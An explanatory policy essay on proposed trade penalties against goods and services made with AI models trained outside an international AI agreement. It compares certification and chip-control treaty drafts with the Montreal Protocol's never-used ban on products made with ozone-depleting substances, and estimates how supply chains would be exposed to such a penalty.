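# Trade penalties on goods and services made with AI trained outside an international agreement

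## What the penalty would do and who has proposed it

An output penalty is a ban, duty or other restriction that a government places on goods or services because someone used a particular kind of AI model to make or deliver them. The idea is part of the debate about international agreements on advanced AI. If a group of states agrees to limit or supervise the training of the most powerful models, states outside the agreement can keep training them as before, and their firms may well sell the results to customers in member states. Members can respond by refusing to sell goods or services to those states, above all the specialised chips that AI runs on, or by refusing to buy from them, for example through an output penalty. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer has the same kind of provision for products made with ozone-depleting substances, but its parties have never used it.

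No such agreement yet binds the United States and China, the two states that lead in AI. They have agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, their presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to remarks by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither step limits training, and at the same summit Donald Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that his government opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

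### Chips, access and products

An agreement could put pressure on non-members through the chips a developer needs to train a model, access to the finished model, and the products firms make with it.

Chips appeal to treaty drafters because so few companies can make them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt work on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at every mental task), describes the supply chain in a post on states that refuse to join. American companies, mostly Nvidia, design the great majority of AI chips, TSMC of Taiwan manufactures almost all of them, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce the most advanced ones. A coalition that included the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands could cut off everyone else's supply of new chips. Governments already restrict chip exports without an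 international agreement. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences for shipments of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States, to stop Chinese firms from using the chips through data centres there, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. Its developer may publish that file, keep it private and sell the model's answers over the internet, or have it stolen. Members could separately forbid their own companies to sell answers to customers in non-member states, and the ban would work as long as the weights stayed private.

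Under an output penalty, members refuse to buy outsiders' products, whereas under chip controls they refuse to sell outsiders chips. Their leverage comes from the size of their markets rather than control of the chip supply, so a coalition of rich importing countries with no chip industry could impose the penalty.

Most of the proposed agreements limit training and mostly leave the running of models unrestricted. Training means adjusting a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, defines a training run as any computational process that optimises those parameters, including fine-tuning, the later adjustment of an existing model. Running a model means giving it questions or tasks while the parameters stay fixed.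 Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) point out in *International Governance of Civilian AI* that running an advanced model takes much less computing power than creating one, so many more people can run it if they obtain its parameters.

A model can be used in a different country from the one where it was trained. A manufacturer in a member state may download a model trained in a non-member state and design goods with it at home, while a manufacturer in a non-member state may do all its design work with a model trained in a member state. An official therefore cannot tell from a shipment's origin where the model used to design the goods was trained.

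Proposals also tend to blur the distinction between outside models and non-compliant models. An outside model is one whose developer trained it in a state that has not joined the agreement, while a non-compliant model is one whose training broke the agreement's standard, wherever that happened. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft written at MIRI, suggests, for example, limits based on the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic, used in training. It would prohibit training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, require approval and monitoring between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, and allow training below 10<sup>22</sup> without approval.

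Now suppose a company in a non-member state trains a small specialised model with 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, which takes sixteen Nvidia H100 chips about a week at half their rated speed, and a nearby factory uses the model to design valves. A company in a member state could have trained the same model without telling anyone. The model is an outside model that meets the standard.

If members penalise outside models, they refuse the valves however the company trains its model, and only its government can change that, by joining the agreement. If members penalise non-compliant models instead, they admit the valves and the company has a reason to keep its training small, but its government has lost a reason to join. Officials would have to establish where the model was trained in the first case and how much computation its training used in the second. If the company had used 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP,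 the case would be even less clear. Training on that scale is lawful only with the approval of authorities whom a non-member does not recognise, so the model could meet the size limit but never the approval requirement.

A penalty aimed at models trained outside the agreement would miss a secret training run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP inside a member state, even though the resulting model would be non-compliant.

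Either way, the objection is to how the valve came about, since the valve itself may be identical to one that a human engineer drew by hand. Trade lawyers call the way a product is made, as distinct from what the finished product is, its process and production method, or PPM. Timber is a common example, because a plank from a plundered forest can serve the buyer just as well as one from a well-managed forest.

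### Certifying states

The idea of an output penalty for AI dates to August 2023, when Robert Trager of Oxford and eleven co-authors published what is still the fullest proposal. They want states to create an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would set minimum standards and judge whether each state's system of AI oversight meets them. Under this approach, called jurisdictional certification, the IAIO would approve or reject a whole country and leave the inspection of companies to that country's regulator. Certifying states is partly meant to avoid having to trace each product. The proposal covers only civilian AI, excluding systems built under a state's direct authority for military or intelligence purposes.

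To pass under the proposal, a state might have to license the development of models above some threshold (for example, 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP), the firms that train large models, and data centres above a certain size, perhaps 1,000 high-end chips. Data centre operators could not rent capacity to unlicensed developers. The IAIO would assess both the state's laws and its capacity to enforce them. For countries too small or poor to run their own regulator, it would inspect firms on the government's behalf, which would make joining easier.

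The IAIO would not impose penalties itself. Members would enforce its judgements through their own trade law, by banning imports from uncertified states and, if they chose, by also withholding chips from them. A short companion piece by Trager, Kreps and Harack, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, says that a commitment to the import ban "would be" one of the standards for certification, while a ban on exporting chips "could be" another. The import ban is therefore the main instrument in this scheme, and the chip control is optional. Later drafts make the chip control the main instrument and the import ban optional.

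The proposal gives several descriptions of what members would keep out, and they differ significantly. The abstract refers to goods whose supply chains "embody" AI from uncertified states. The chapter on enforcement refers to "relevant AI products" and requires that only certified states take part in the supply chain. A checklist of duties for member governments calls for import standards under which any AI "involved in product development" must have been trained in a certified state.

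Whether the valve could be sold without penalty depends on which of these rules applies. It contains no AI, so it is probably not an AI product, and the wording in the enforcement chapter would let it through. The checklist would stop it because the valve's designers used an outside model. Under the abstract, the outcome depends on whether a valve can embody the software that helped to design it. If a developer trained a talking toy's model in a certified state but a factory in an uncertified state assembled the toy, it would satisfy the checklist and fail the enforcement chapter's test. A government that wanted to legislate would have to pick one of these rules. The checklist's version is by far the most ambitious, since firms can use AI somewhere in the development of almost anything.

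Trager and colleagues base much of their case on aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, audits how well each state oversees its airlines but cannot ground them. The US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines from operating in the United States if it finds that the country's oversight falls short of the international standards. The test applies to the country, so a careful airline suffers for its regulator's failings, just as the valve-maker would. Shipping works similarly, since port authorities can detain or refuse ships from states that neglect their duties.

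As evidence that such arrangements succeed, the authors report that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. They also cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects*, which found that treaties with a trade component are much more likely to achieve their aims. Neither finding isolates the effect of shutting a country out of a market, and aircraft improved a great deal between 1944 and 2019 for other reasons. More importantly, an airliner has its nationality painted on the side, so an inspector can easily tell which rule applies, but a valve has no comparable mark to show whether it was made with AI trained outside the agreement. The authors partly concede this, noting that software is harder to control than physical goods and that the legal mechanisms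 would have to develop further.

### Making enforcement a condition of membership

Harack (2024), in *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification*, a set of slides on the proposal, describes a "basic" and a "strong" version of the scheme. In the basic version, each participating country chooses whether to restrict trade with uncertified states. In the strong version, a country must put the restrictions into domestic law before the IAIO will certify it. Harack says neither version needs a treaty.

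The strong version addresses a well-known weakness of international agreements. A government that punishes another state loses cheap imports and may face retaliation against its own exporters, while the benefit goes to every member. Each government would therefore prefer that another did the punishing, and this free-rider problem usually makes enforcement weak. The strong version responds by making enforcement a condition of certification. A member that goes on buying from uncertified states puts its own certificate at risk, and with it its exporters' access to every other member's market. Members who wanted to stop enforcing would have to organise to change the rules, and the difficulty of doing so helps keep the ban in place.

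Trager and colleagues claim only that this reverses the usual logic "to some extent", and the caution is justified, because the IAIO still has to withdraw the certificate from a member that ignores violations. If that member is a big economy, the governments on the IAIO's board will have much the same reasons to hesitate as under an ordinary treaty. The free-rider problem remains, though it is smaller because one body decides about its own members, instead of every government having to decide about every offender.

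The authors also admit that the strong version takes more political will to launch and could collapse suddenly. They write that if an important state left, others might follow until the agreement was reduced to the basic version, if it survived at all, and that losing a few key markets could be enough. They do not explain the mechanism, but it is easy to infer. When a large economy loses its certificate, every remaining member must by law stop importing the goods that that economy's firms make with its models. Membership then costs more because of the lost trade, and it is worth less because a certificate gives access to a smaller market. A government that was content to stay may now do better outside, and if it leaves, the next has more reason to follow. The easy way to prevent further exits is to let members decide for themselves whether to enforce the penalty, which would turn the agreement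 back into the basic version.

Trager and colleagues reply that the same kind of condition has worked in parts of maritime regulation. But no country's departure from a shipping agreement would matter as much as the United States or China leaving an AI agreement.

### Treaties that press through chips

Trager and colleagues would allow the largest training runs under licence. The drafts that came out of MIRI after the book would stop them until someone knows how to build superintelligence safely. These drafts set the limit at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the figure given in 2023 as an example of where licensing might begin.

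In the If Anyone Builds It draft, each party would ban training above that ceiling and adjusting a trained model with more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Parties would move every cluster of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s into declared facilities that international inspectors can visit. By default, they would deny sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to non-members. The If Anyone Builds It commentary on this article describes the right to make and own chips as an incentive to join. Non-members could still rent chips in member states over the internet, monitored by the inspectors, but the drafters add that parties could also block these rentals and non-members' paid access to models.

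Article XII of the same draft lists trade restrictions among the measures that parties should normally try before they resort to sabotage, seizure or military attack on AI hardware. The trigger is credible evidence that a state or other actor is working towards superintelligence in breach of the treaty's limits. The restrictions are sanctions on a country or organisation for what it is doing. They do not depend on how a particular shipment of goods was made, so customs officers do not have to find that out.

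Scher and colleagues also focus on hardware. They imagine a coalition led by the United States and China that tracks chips, limits training and restricts some kinds of research. They expect the two countries' influence to bring in nearly every other state, with access to computing facilities as an inducement and "standard tools such as economic sanctions" where inducements fail. They say the political will for this does not yet exist.

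Output penalties have nevertheless returned in a narrower form. In its post on non-members, MIRI recommends import bans on AI services developed in countries outside the agreement, and calls this a "straightforward" stick. It argues that companies that avoid the agreement's safety and monitoring costs can undersell companies that bear them, and that the disadvantaged companies will lobby their governments against joining. A proposal addressed to middle powers, countries that cannot win a race to superintelligence and fear its outcome, includes a similar measure. According to eva b's summary on the forum LessWrong, members would control exports of AI hardware and software, restrict imports of AI services from non-members, and escalate if necessary through targeted sanctions to broad embargoes.

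Both proposals would penalise services whose provider is known, such as a chatbot or a coding assistant, but neither mentions goods like the valve. That limit makes sense if the aim is to protect members' AI companies, because chatbots compete with other chatbots. It does less for a member's valve-makers, who may have to compete with a foreign factory that has better design software than they can lawfully get.

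Adding the wider 2023 penalty, which covers goods, would give the If Anyone Builds It draft a measure between refusing to sell a country chips and bombing its data centres. A standing penalty on the country's products would apply without waiting for proof that a particular project aims at superintelligence. It would also make the draft more complicated. Inspectors can count chips, and frontier training takes thousands of them in one place, but nobody can count the uses of a model in the design of imported goods. Parties would therefore be adding a rule that they cannot verify to a treaty whose drafters say its stability depends on verification.

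The penalty would add less to the agreement Scher and colleagues propose. Because the coalition would include both the United States and China, it would have enormous markets and the penalty would hurt, but few countries would remain outside to face it. Their limits would also prohibit new training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP while permitting continued use of existing AI. By their figures, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>. A factory could keep using either of them, but a new model trained with as much compute would be banned. To apply the penalty, members would have to distinguish valves designed with the old model from valves designed with the new one.

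The middle powers have the strongest reason to want a wider penalty, because many of them can close their markets but have no chip supply to cut off. But they would be aiming the penalty at the United States and China, whose AI services and trade they depend on, and either country could offer individual members good terms for abandoning it.

In all of these cases the penalty works by taking away sales. That can sway a company, or a government that cares about its exporters, but it is much less likely to sway a government that believes superintelligence would bring it decisive military power. An output penalty therefore suits an agreement to license commercial AI, like the one Trager and colleagues had in mind, better than it suits a global halt. Its value to a halt also depends on how well the chip controls work. MIRI expects that non-members without new chips could neither train frontier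 models in reasonable time nor run existing ones at a competitive price, which would leave little output to penalise. If MIRI is wrong because outsiders learn to make their own chips or to train with fewer, members would need the penalty, and they would be refusing goods from many foreign firms with capable and cheap models.

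## The Montreal Protocol's unused rule on products made with ozone-depleting substances

The Montreal Protocol is the closest precedent for an output penalty on AI. Governments adopted it in 1987 to cut the production and use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. The main ones were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used to cool refrigerators, blow foam, propel sprays and clean electronics, and halons, used in fire extinguishers. These chemicals do the same damage wherever they are released, so a treaty that only moved production to countries outside it would have achieved little.

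At first, the Montreal Protocol required developed countries to halve their production and consumption of five CFCs by 1998 and hold three halons at their 1986 level. By the end of 1992, these countries had agreed to phase out halons by the end of 1993 and CFCs by the end of 1995, apart from a few essential uses. Developing countries with low consumption had about ten years longer. These dates come from the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997). Article 4 of the Protocol covers trade between parties (states that have joined) and states that have not joined.

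### From chemicals to goods

Article 4 first restricts trade in the chemicals themselves. The 1987 text, published by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) as *Article 4*, required parties to stop importing them from non-parties within one year of the treaty's entry into force, and the import ban began in January 1990. The ban on exports to non-parties originally bound only developing-country parties, from 1993, but later amendments extended it to every party. Also from 1993, a country could no longer subtract its exports to non-parties when calculating its consumption, which gave exporters a reason to persuade their customers' governments to join.

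Paragraph 3 covers products that contain the chemicals, and gave the parties three years to list them. A working group met in Nairobi in December 1990 to draft the list, and UNEP's *Report of the Fifth Meeting of the Open-Ended Working Group* (1990) includes a long inventory, from aeroplanes and vending machines to party noisemakers. The group recommended shortening it based on how much of the chemicals each product carried into trade, how easily an official could recognise the product, and how easily a test could detect the chemical inside. The final list, Annex D, has six categories: vehicle air conditioners, refrigeration and air-conditioning equipment, non-medical aerosols, portable fire extinguishers, insulation boards and pipe covers, and pre-polymers (chemical mixtures for making foam). It took effect in May 1992, and parties that had not objected to it had a year to ban imports of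 those goods from non-parties. The working group also decided that the ban could not cover equipment shipped empty, so a non-party could still export a refrigerator for someone else to fill with CFCs on arrival.

Paragraph 4, which covers products made with the chemicals but not containing them, is the part that resembles an output penalty on the valve designed with an outside model. The 1987 text gave the parties five years to "determine the feasibility of banning or restricting" imports of these products from non-parties. They would draw up a list of products and act on it only if they found a ban feasible. The amended text, also published as UNEP's *Article 4*, sets the deadline at 1 January 1994 and requires the same judgement for groups of chemicals that the parties controlled later.

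Products made with ozone-depleting substances but not containing them ranged from electronics to flash-frozen food. A manufacturer might wash grease off a circuit board with CFC-113, a solvent that then evaporated. Foam was harder to classify. The Nairobi group treated rigid insulating foam as containing CFCs, because the gas stays trapped in it, but classed the flexible foam in cushions and the extruded foam in food packaging as only made with them.

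The remaining paragraphs discourage exports of the relevant technology to non-parties and forbid new subsidies for them. Paragraph 8 lets the parties exempt a non-party from the trade restrictions if they find that it fully complies with the limits and it has supplied data to prove it. They did this in 1993 for Malta, Jordan, Poland and Turkey, which had not finished ratifying a 1990 amendment. UNEP's *Decision V/3* kept the four exempt until the next annual meeting, on condition that by 31 March 1994 they sent figures showing they had respected the limits throughout 1993.

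Article 4 therefore restricts trade with countries outside the Protocol but exempts those that comply with its limits anyway. Compliance is assessed from a country's national figures, much as it would be under jurisdictional certification. Under a similar clause in an AI agreement, the valve could enter freely if the government of the country where it was made showed that nobody there had trained a model above the limits.

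### The finding of November 1993

Delegates had doubts about product bans well before the deadline. In Nairobi they discussed whether restrictions on goods containing CFCs would still be necessary when so many countries were joining, and how officials could enforce a long list of goods containing small or incidental quantities. UNEP's account of the meeting also records a warning that a ban on goods made with the chemicals might be hard to justify under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main treaty on world trade, if it was difficult to determine how the goods were made.

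In November 1992, through UNEP's *Decision IV/27*, the parties asked their expert advisory body, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), to study the question and report by the end of March 1993. The study is the fourth chapter of UNEP's *Montreal Protocol. 1993 Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (1993). Stephen Andersen, a co-chair of the panel, presented its conclusions in Geneva a few months later.

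According to UNEP's *Report of the Ninth Meeting of the Open-Ended Working Group* (1993), Andersen explained that many kinds of products retained no trace of the ozone-depleting substances used to make them. Others retained traces, but inspectors could detect them only with great difficulty. The best method was gas chromatography, which vaporizes a sample and separates its components as they pass through a narrow tube, but introducing such tests would cause many administrative, technical and regulatory problems. Andersen added that the phase-out might be complete before any detection system was running, and that almost all countries with export potential had already ratified the Protocol.

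The OECD's summary of the study adds that CFCs used as solvents in electronics would be undetectable, and that tests for some other goods were technically possible but highly expensive. The panel concluded that detecting the very small amounts used in making each product would cost far more than the benefit to the ozone layer was worth. Neither account gives the price of a test, the size of the residues or the value of the trade affected, so readers have to trust the panel's comparison.

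The comparison, as the OECD reports it, also omits one possible benefit. Besides protecting ozone directly by reducing sales of goods made with CFCs, a ban could persuade a government to join the protocol and phase the chemicals out altogether. That could justify a much more expensive system of tests. By 1993, however, few exporting countries were still outside the protocol.

The parties accepted the panel's advice in Bangkok in November. In UNEP's *Decision V/17*, they found that a ban or restriction was not feasible "under the Protocol at this stage" and asked the panel to review the question regularly. A British minister told MPs in UK Parliament's *Ozone Working Group Montreal Protocol* that the main issue in Bangkok was money for developing countries.

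The Protocol still allows individual parties to adopt stricter measures than it requires. The US Environmental Protection Agency had already done so in January 1993, when its *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* prohibited the sale of certain nonessential products "containing or produced with CFCs". These included flexible and packaging foam, which the Nairobi group had classed as not containing CFCs. This rule was easier to apply than the one the parties were considering, because it covered only selected products and applied whatever country they came from. Under paragraph 4, an official who found traces of CFCs in a cushion would also have had to establish where it was made, since developing countries that had joined the Protocol could lawfully go on using CFCs for years.

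There is little evidence of the regular reviews. TEAP (1997) discussed products made with but not containing methyl bromide, a pesticide that the parties had added to the Protocol in 1992. But UNEP's index *Decisions on restrictions on trade with non-Parties* lists no later decision on goods made with the original CFCs and halons, and none on goods made with the next group of chemicals, on which the parties were due to make a judgement by August 1997. That year the OECD thought it unlikely that anyone would ever activate the measure.

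### Untraceable or unnecessary

Andersen's reasons support two explanations. The rule may have failed because officials could not tell which goods had been made with CFCs, or the parties may no longer have needed it because nearly every state had joined and the chemicals were being phased out. The difference matters for AI because an output penalty would face a similar detection problem but might be introduced while important states were still outside the agreement.

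The timetable supports the second explanation. Annex D took about 29 months from the Nairobi draft to the deadline for national bans. If the parties had started drafting a list of goods made with CFCs in November 1993 and worked at the same pace, the bans would have begun around April 1996, a few months after developed countries were due to stop using CFCs. But that deadline applied only to parties, and a non-party could have kept exporting electronics cleaned with CFCs. The phase-out therefore made the ban unnecessary only because so few exporters remained outside the protocol.

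The parties also abandoned a measure that was easier to enforce, a ban on products that still contained the chemicals. UNEP's *Decision IV/28* asked the panel to report by March 1994 on a list of products containing the second group of controlled chemicals, which included carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform. The parties never adopted a list. According to the OECD, they decided that a ban wasn't worth the effort because the chemicals would have been gone before it began and the main producers had joined the protocol.

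Methyl bromide is evidence for the first explanation. When the parties discussed trade in it in 1997, developed countries had eight years left before their phase-out and developing countries had eighteen. Only 72 of the Protocol's 163 parties had ratified the amendment that brought it under control. A ban on goods made with methyl bromide could therefore have affected many states for years. But the parties restricted only trade in the pesticide itself, and did not even commit to studying later whether they could ban the goods. The OECD says it was practically impossible to verify whether a producer had used methyl bromide.

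Either obstacle alone could therefore stop a product ban, and in 1993 both were present. For electronics, the lack of traces was probably decisive, because no border test would have worked. High membership may explain why the parties did not look harder for an alternative. Neither account of the panel's study mentions inspecting factories or requiring exporters to document their methods, either of which would have avoided the need to find residues.

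### What brought states in

The ban could have worked as a threat even though it never took effect. Exporters did not know until late 1993 that the parties would drop it, so a company planning a new factory had to consider that it might lose its foreign customers.

South Korea is the best example. According to the OECD, which draws on work by Duncan Brack, domestic production met 36 per cent of Korea's consumption of the chemicals in 1989 and 52 per cent in 1990, and the country could probably have become self-sufficient. It would then have had little reason to fear a ban on trade in the chemicals. But Korea also exported $13.5 billion worth of electronics in 1989. Staying outside the Protocol threatened its access to American and European markets, and it joined in 1992.

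Electronics were a standard example of goods made with CFCs but not containing them, so Korean exporters had good reason to worry about paragraph 4. If their government had waited until the end of 1993, it would have known that these restrictions would not be imposed. The OECD is not entirely consistent about which goods were at risk, since it also describes the threat to Korea as restrictions on goods containing CFCs, which would include refrigerators and air-conditioned cars.

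Korea may have joined for other reasons. The OECD lists several, including financial aid, technical help, the ten-year grace period and signs that multinational companies were abandoning CFCs. UNEP's *Report of the Secretariat* (1993) makes the financial aid and the grace period look like weaker reasons, because it places Korea among six developing countries that did not qualify for the grace period because they consumed too much. Under its initial terms, Korea was due to stop using CFCs by 1996 and to pay $919,330 a year into the fund that helped poorer countries, though its government may have expected to qualify for the grace period once consumption fell.

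That leaves trade as a strong explanation, though not necessarily trade in electronics. Korea still imported nearly half of the chemicals it used in 1990, and joining kept suppliers from cutting it off. Joining did not immediately reduce Korea's consumption of CFCs and halons, which was 15 per cent higher in 1994 than in 1986, according to the OECD.

Brack's study of the Protocol's trade provisions concludes that they contributed significantly to its success in attracting signatories. The order of events complicates this view, because the provisions were in the 1987 text, yet very few developing countries apart from Mexico joined until after a 1990 meeting in London created the fund. India and China made clear that they would join only if they received adequate financial help. Membership grew rapidly after the parties set the fund's first budget at $160 million for 1991 to 1993 and assessed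 a further $80 million to cover those two countries.

The OECD considers it impossible to separate the effects of the trade restrictions from those of aid, but suggests how the two may have worked together. The fund brought in India and China, which together had nearly 40 per cent of the world's population. Their entry left non-parties with a much smaller market, and the trade restrictions then made joining worthwhile for practically everyone else. This account fits the dates better than one in which trade restrictions alone persuaded countries to join. It also implies that the threat of restrictions was strongest after the countries hardest to persuade had already joined for other reasons.

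States kept joining after the parties dropped the ban on goods made with CFCs. In September 1993, UNEP recorded about 50 developing countries still outside the Protocol. By 1997 only 24 states of any kind remained outside, with a combined population of around 120 million. The latecomers evidently did not need the threat in paragraph 4, but few of them were significant exporters, so their joining is little evidence of why Korea joined. Other inducements remained, including the fund, the ban on trade in the chemicals and the restrictions on products containing them.

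### Ozone-depleting substances and AI models

The restrictions in Article 4 have rough equivalents in the AI proposals. Withholding chips resembles withholding CFCs, since both deprive outsiders of an input they need. A talking toy with an AI model inside resembles a refrigerator containing CFCs. A valve designed with an AI model resembles a circuit board cleaned with CFCs, since neither product contains what was used to make it.

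**Number of uses.** CFCs were widely used in industry, and Americans spent about $28 billion on goods and services involving them in 1987, according to a study that the OECD quotes. But they did a limited number of jobs, mainly cooling, blowing foam, propelling sprays and cleaning, so an expert could work out which industries were likely to use them. The uses of a general-purpose AI model can't be listed in this way, because the same model can draft a contract, program a machine tool and suggest a shape for a valve. CFC cleaning also took equipment and regular deliveries of solvent, which a factory inspector could look for, whereas an engineer may consult a model from a laptop and leave no physical evidence in the factory.

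**Residues.** Some goods made with CFCs retained detectable traces. Software used to design a valve leaves no chemical residue in it, although text, code and images may contain other clues to how they were made. Chemical tests had limits even when inspectors had the substance itself. At the Geneva meeting another expert, Gary Taylor, noted that recycled and newly made halons could be chemically indistinguishable, according to UNEP's record. The Protocol's limits did not count recycled chemicals, and smugglers later disguised new CFCs as recycled ones. By 1997 illegal trade was estimated at 20,000 tonnes a year. The parties responded by making import and export licences compulsory, because chemical tests could not distinguish lawful shipments from unlawful ones. Inspectors would have the same difficulty distinguishing goods designed with permitted old models from those designed with banned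 new ones.

The harm also arises differently. Cleaning another circuit board releases more CFCs, so refusing the board can directly reduce the damage. Designing another valve does not require training the model again, so refusing the valve helps only if the lost income discourages someone from training the next model or persuades a government to join the agreement. The panel's comparison of testing costs with the ozone saved per product has no direct equivalent for AI, because officials would have to estimate how refusing products affects investment and diplomacy.

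Manufacturers threatened with losing their export markets could replace CFCs, and doing so cost less than industry had predicted. DuPont, the largest American producer, announced in 1986 that alternatives could be available in volume within five years. The OECD reported that Texas Instruments saved more than $300,000 a year by changing its production processes so that its circuit boards needed less cleaning. As alternatives improved, exporters had less to gain from continuing to use CFCs.

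Under the 2023 licensing proposal, an exporter could similarly switch to a model from a certified state. Switching may be much quicker than rebuilding a production line, but the exporter could switch back just as quickly. An agreement to halt frontier training would keep permitted models below a fixed ceiling, while outsiders' models might keep improving. Exporters would then gain more and more from using a forbidden model, whereas the advantage of using CFCs shrank.

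Parties to the Montreal Protocol could tolerate a gap in enforcement in 1993 because CFCs would soon disappear from developed countries and every use required a fresh supply. Neither is true of AI. The proposed halt and licensing have no fixed end date, and a copied model is not used up, so cutting off new supplies cannot remove the copies already in circulation. Members of an AI agreement could not expect the problem to go away while they worked out how to trace goods. However, a tracing system that took several years to build would still be needed when it was ready.

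A few places dominate frontier AI, as they did the old chemical industry. In the OECD's table of twenty large users, the United States, the European Community, Japan and Russia accounted for about 85 per cent of the CFCs and halons consumed in 1986. The important difference is that the Protocol's early negotiations centred on the biggest producers and consumers, and its trade measures then put pressure on smaller ones. Korea accounted for 1 per cent of the same total, and China, which joined after the offer of money, for about 4 per cent.

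An AI coalition that included both the United States and China could put similar pressure on a country like Korea. If either stayed outside, it would still have a huge domestic market, and nothing in the history of Article 4 suggests that the threat of losing exports would be enough to make it join.

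## Deciding which goods and services are covered

A government that adopts an output penalty must specify which goods and services it covers. The narrowest version covers only outside models themselves, and the widest covers everything a non-member exports. Wider coverage puts more of a non-member's income at risk, but it also requires officials to know more about how foreign firms work, unless it covers all of the country's exports.

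### From a single model to a country's whole trade

The narrowest rule would stop people in member states from buying an outside model or paying for access to one, for example through a subscription to a coding assistant. MIRI's proposal and the middle-power proposal cover about this much. The seller is identifiable and takes payments, and customers can usually find a substitute from a member state. However, if a developer publishes its weights for free, there is no sale for the rule to block. A hosting company in a member state can then download the weights, run the model on its own machines and charge for the answers.

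A slightly wider rule also covers products that contain a model trained outside the agreement, such as the talking toy. The model crosses the border inside the product, so an inspector can examine it or demand a list of the product's software. But the manufacturer could avoid the rule by having the toy send each question to a model on a server abroad, or by installing the model in an update after the sale. The Montreal Protocol left a similar gap for refrigerators shipped without refrigerant.

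Members could also cover services delivered with an outside model. For example, a translation agency in a non-member state might have the model draft each text and pay staff to correct it. Members have a good reason to include such services, because a developer could otherwise avoid a penalty on its model by selling finished translations instead of subscriptions. But these services are hard to identify, because the customer receives a document that a person or a permitted model could have written, and the agency may use several models in a day.

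A rule on goods designed or made with an outside model would cover the valve. It would expose far more trade to penalties than a rule on chatbots, and it would protect valve-makers in member states as well as AI companies. It would also have to define use. An engineer who asks a model to suggest the valve's shape has clearly used it to design the product. Polishing an email to a steel supplier with the model arguably counts as use too, at least under the checklist that Trager and colleagues propose. A workable rule would have to list the uses that count, such as generating a design, programming a machine tool or inspecting finished parts.

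Finally, members could penalise everything a non-member exports. Officials would only need to know where goods come from, which customs services already establish to charge tariffs. But a coffee grower who has never used AI would pay the penalty, while a valve designed in a member state with a model trained outside the agreement would escape it. Exporters could not avoid the penalty by changing models, so it would work only by putting pressure on their government. Members would also lose more trade than under the other options, and the measure would be hard to distinguish from ordinary economic sanctions.

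### Fifty suppliers

Any rule on goods made with an outside model has to deal with suppliers as well as the final manufacturer. Suppose a machine contains parts or work from 50 suppliers, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of using an outside model. The chance that none of them does is 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 8 per cent, so about 92 per cent of such machines would be made partly with an outside model. If each supplier's chance were 1 per cent, the share would be about 39 per cent. To keep the share to 10 per cent, each supplier's chance would have to be about 0.2 per cent.

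Five per cent is a reasonable guess. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, found that 20 per cent of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 per cent in 2024. If the 50 suppliers resembled those firms, and a quarter of the users chose an outside model, the probability for each supplier would be 5 per cent. The survey counts firms that use AI for anything, including marketing, so it overstates use in design and production. It may also miss some use, because managers do not always know what their staff use. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2025 survey by the research company Gartner in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools.

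The result depends heavily on the assumption that suppliers choose independently. Suppliers in one industry often buy the same design software, and firms in one country may favour the same model. If the 50 suppliers fell into ten groups of five, and every firm in a group made the same choice, about 60 per cent of machines would be untouched. If all 50 made the same choice, 95 per cent would be. Clustering leaves more products untouched but makes their status less stable, because one software company that switches models can change the status of all its customers' products at once.

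Two other simplifications bias the result in opposite directions. The calculation stops at 50 suppliers, though each has suppliers of its own, and counting them would leave fewer products untouched. It also holds the probability fixed, although a penalty is meant to lower it by giving suppliers a reason to switch. The 8 per cent better describes trade on the first day of the rule than trade several years later.

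### A minimum share of value

The obvious remedy is to ignore small contributions. Suppose each of the 50 suppliers provides 2 per cent of the machine's value, and the penalty applies only if the suppliers that used an outside model together provide more than a set share of that value. As before, the suppliers in the table use outside models independently of one another.

| Probability that a supplier uses an outside model | Machines untouched | Machines penalised above a 10% share | Machines penalised above a 25% share |
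|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 61% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 5% | 8% | 4% | under 0.01% |
| 20% | about 0.001% | 95% | 19% |

If 5 per cent of suppliers use outside models, a 10 per cent minimum makes the rule manageable by cutting the share of machines penalised from 92 per cent to 4 per cent. The same minimum exempts hardly any machines once 20 per cent of suppliers use outside models. A government that set the minimum when these models were rare would have to keep raising it as they spread, or accept that the penalty had become close to a general ban.

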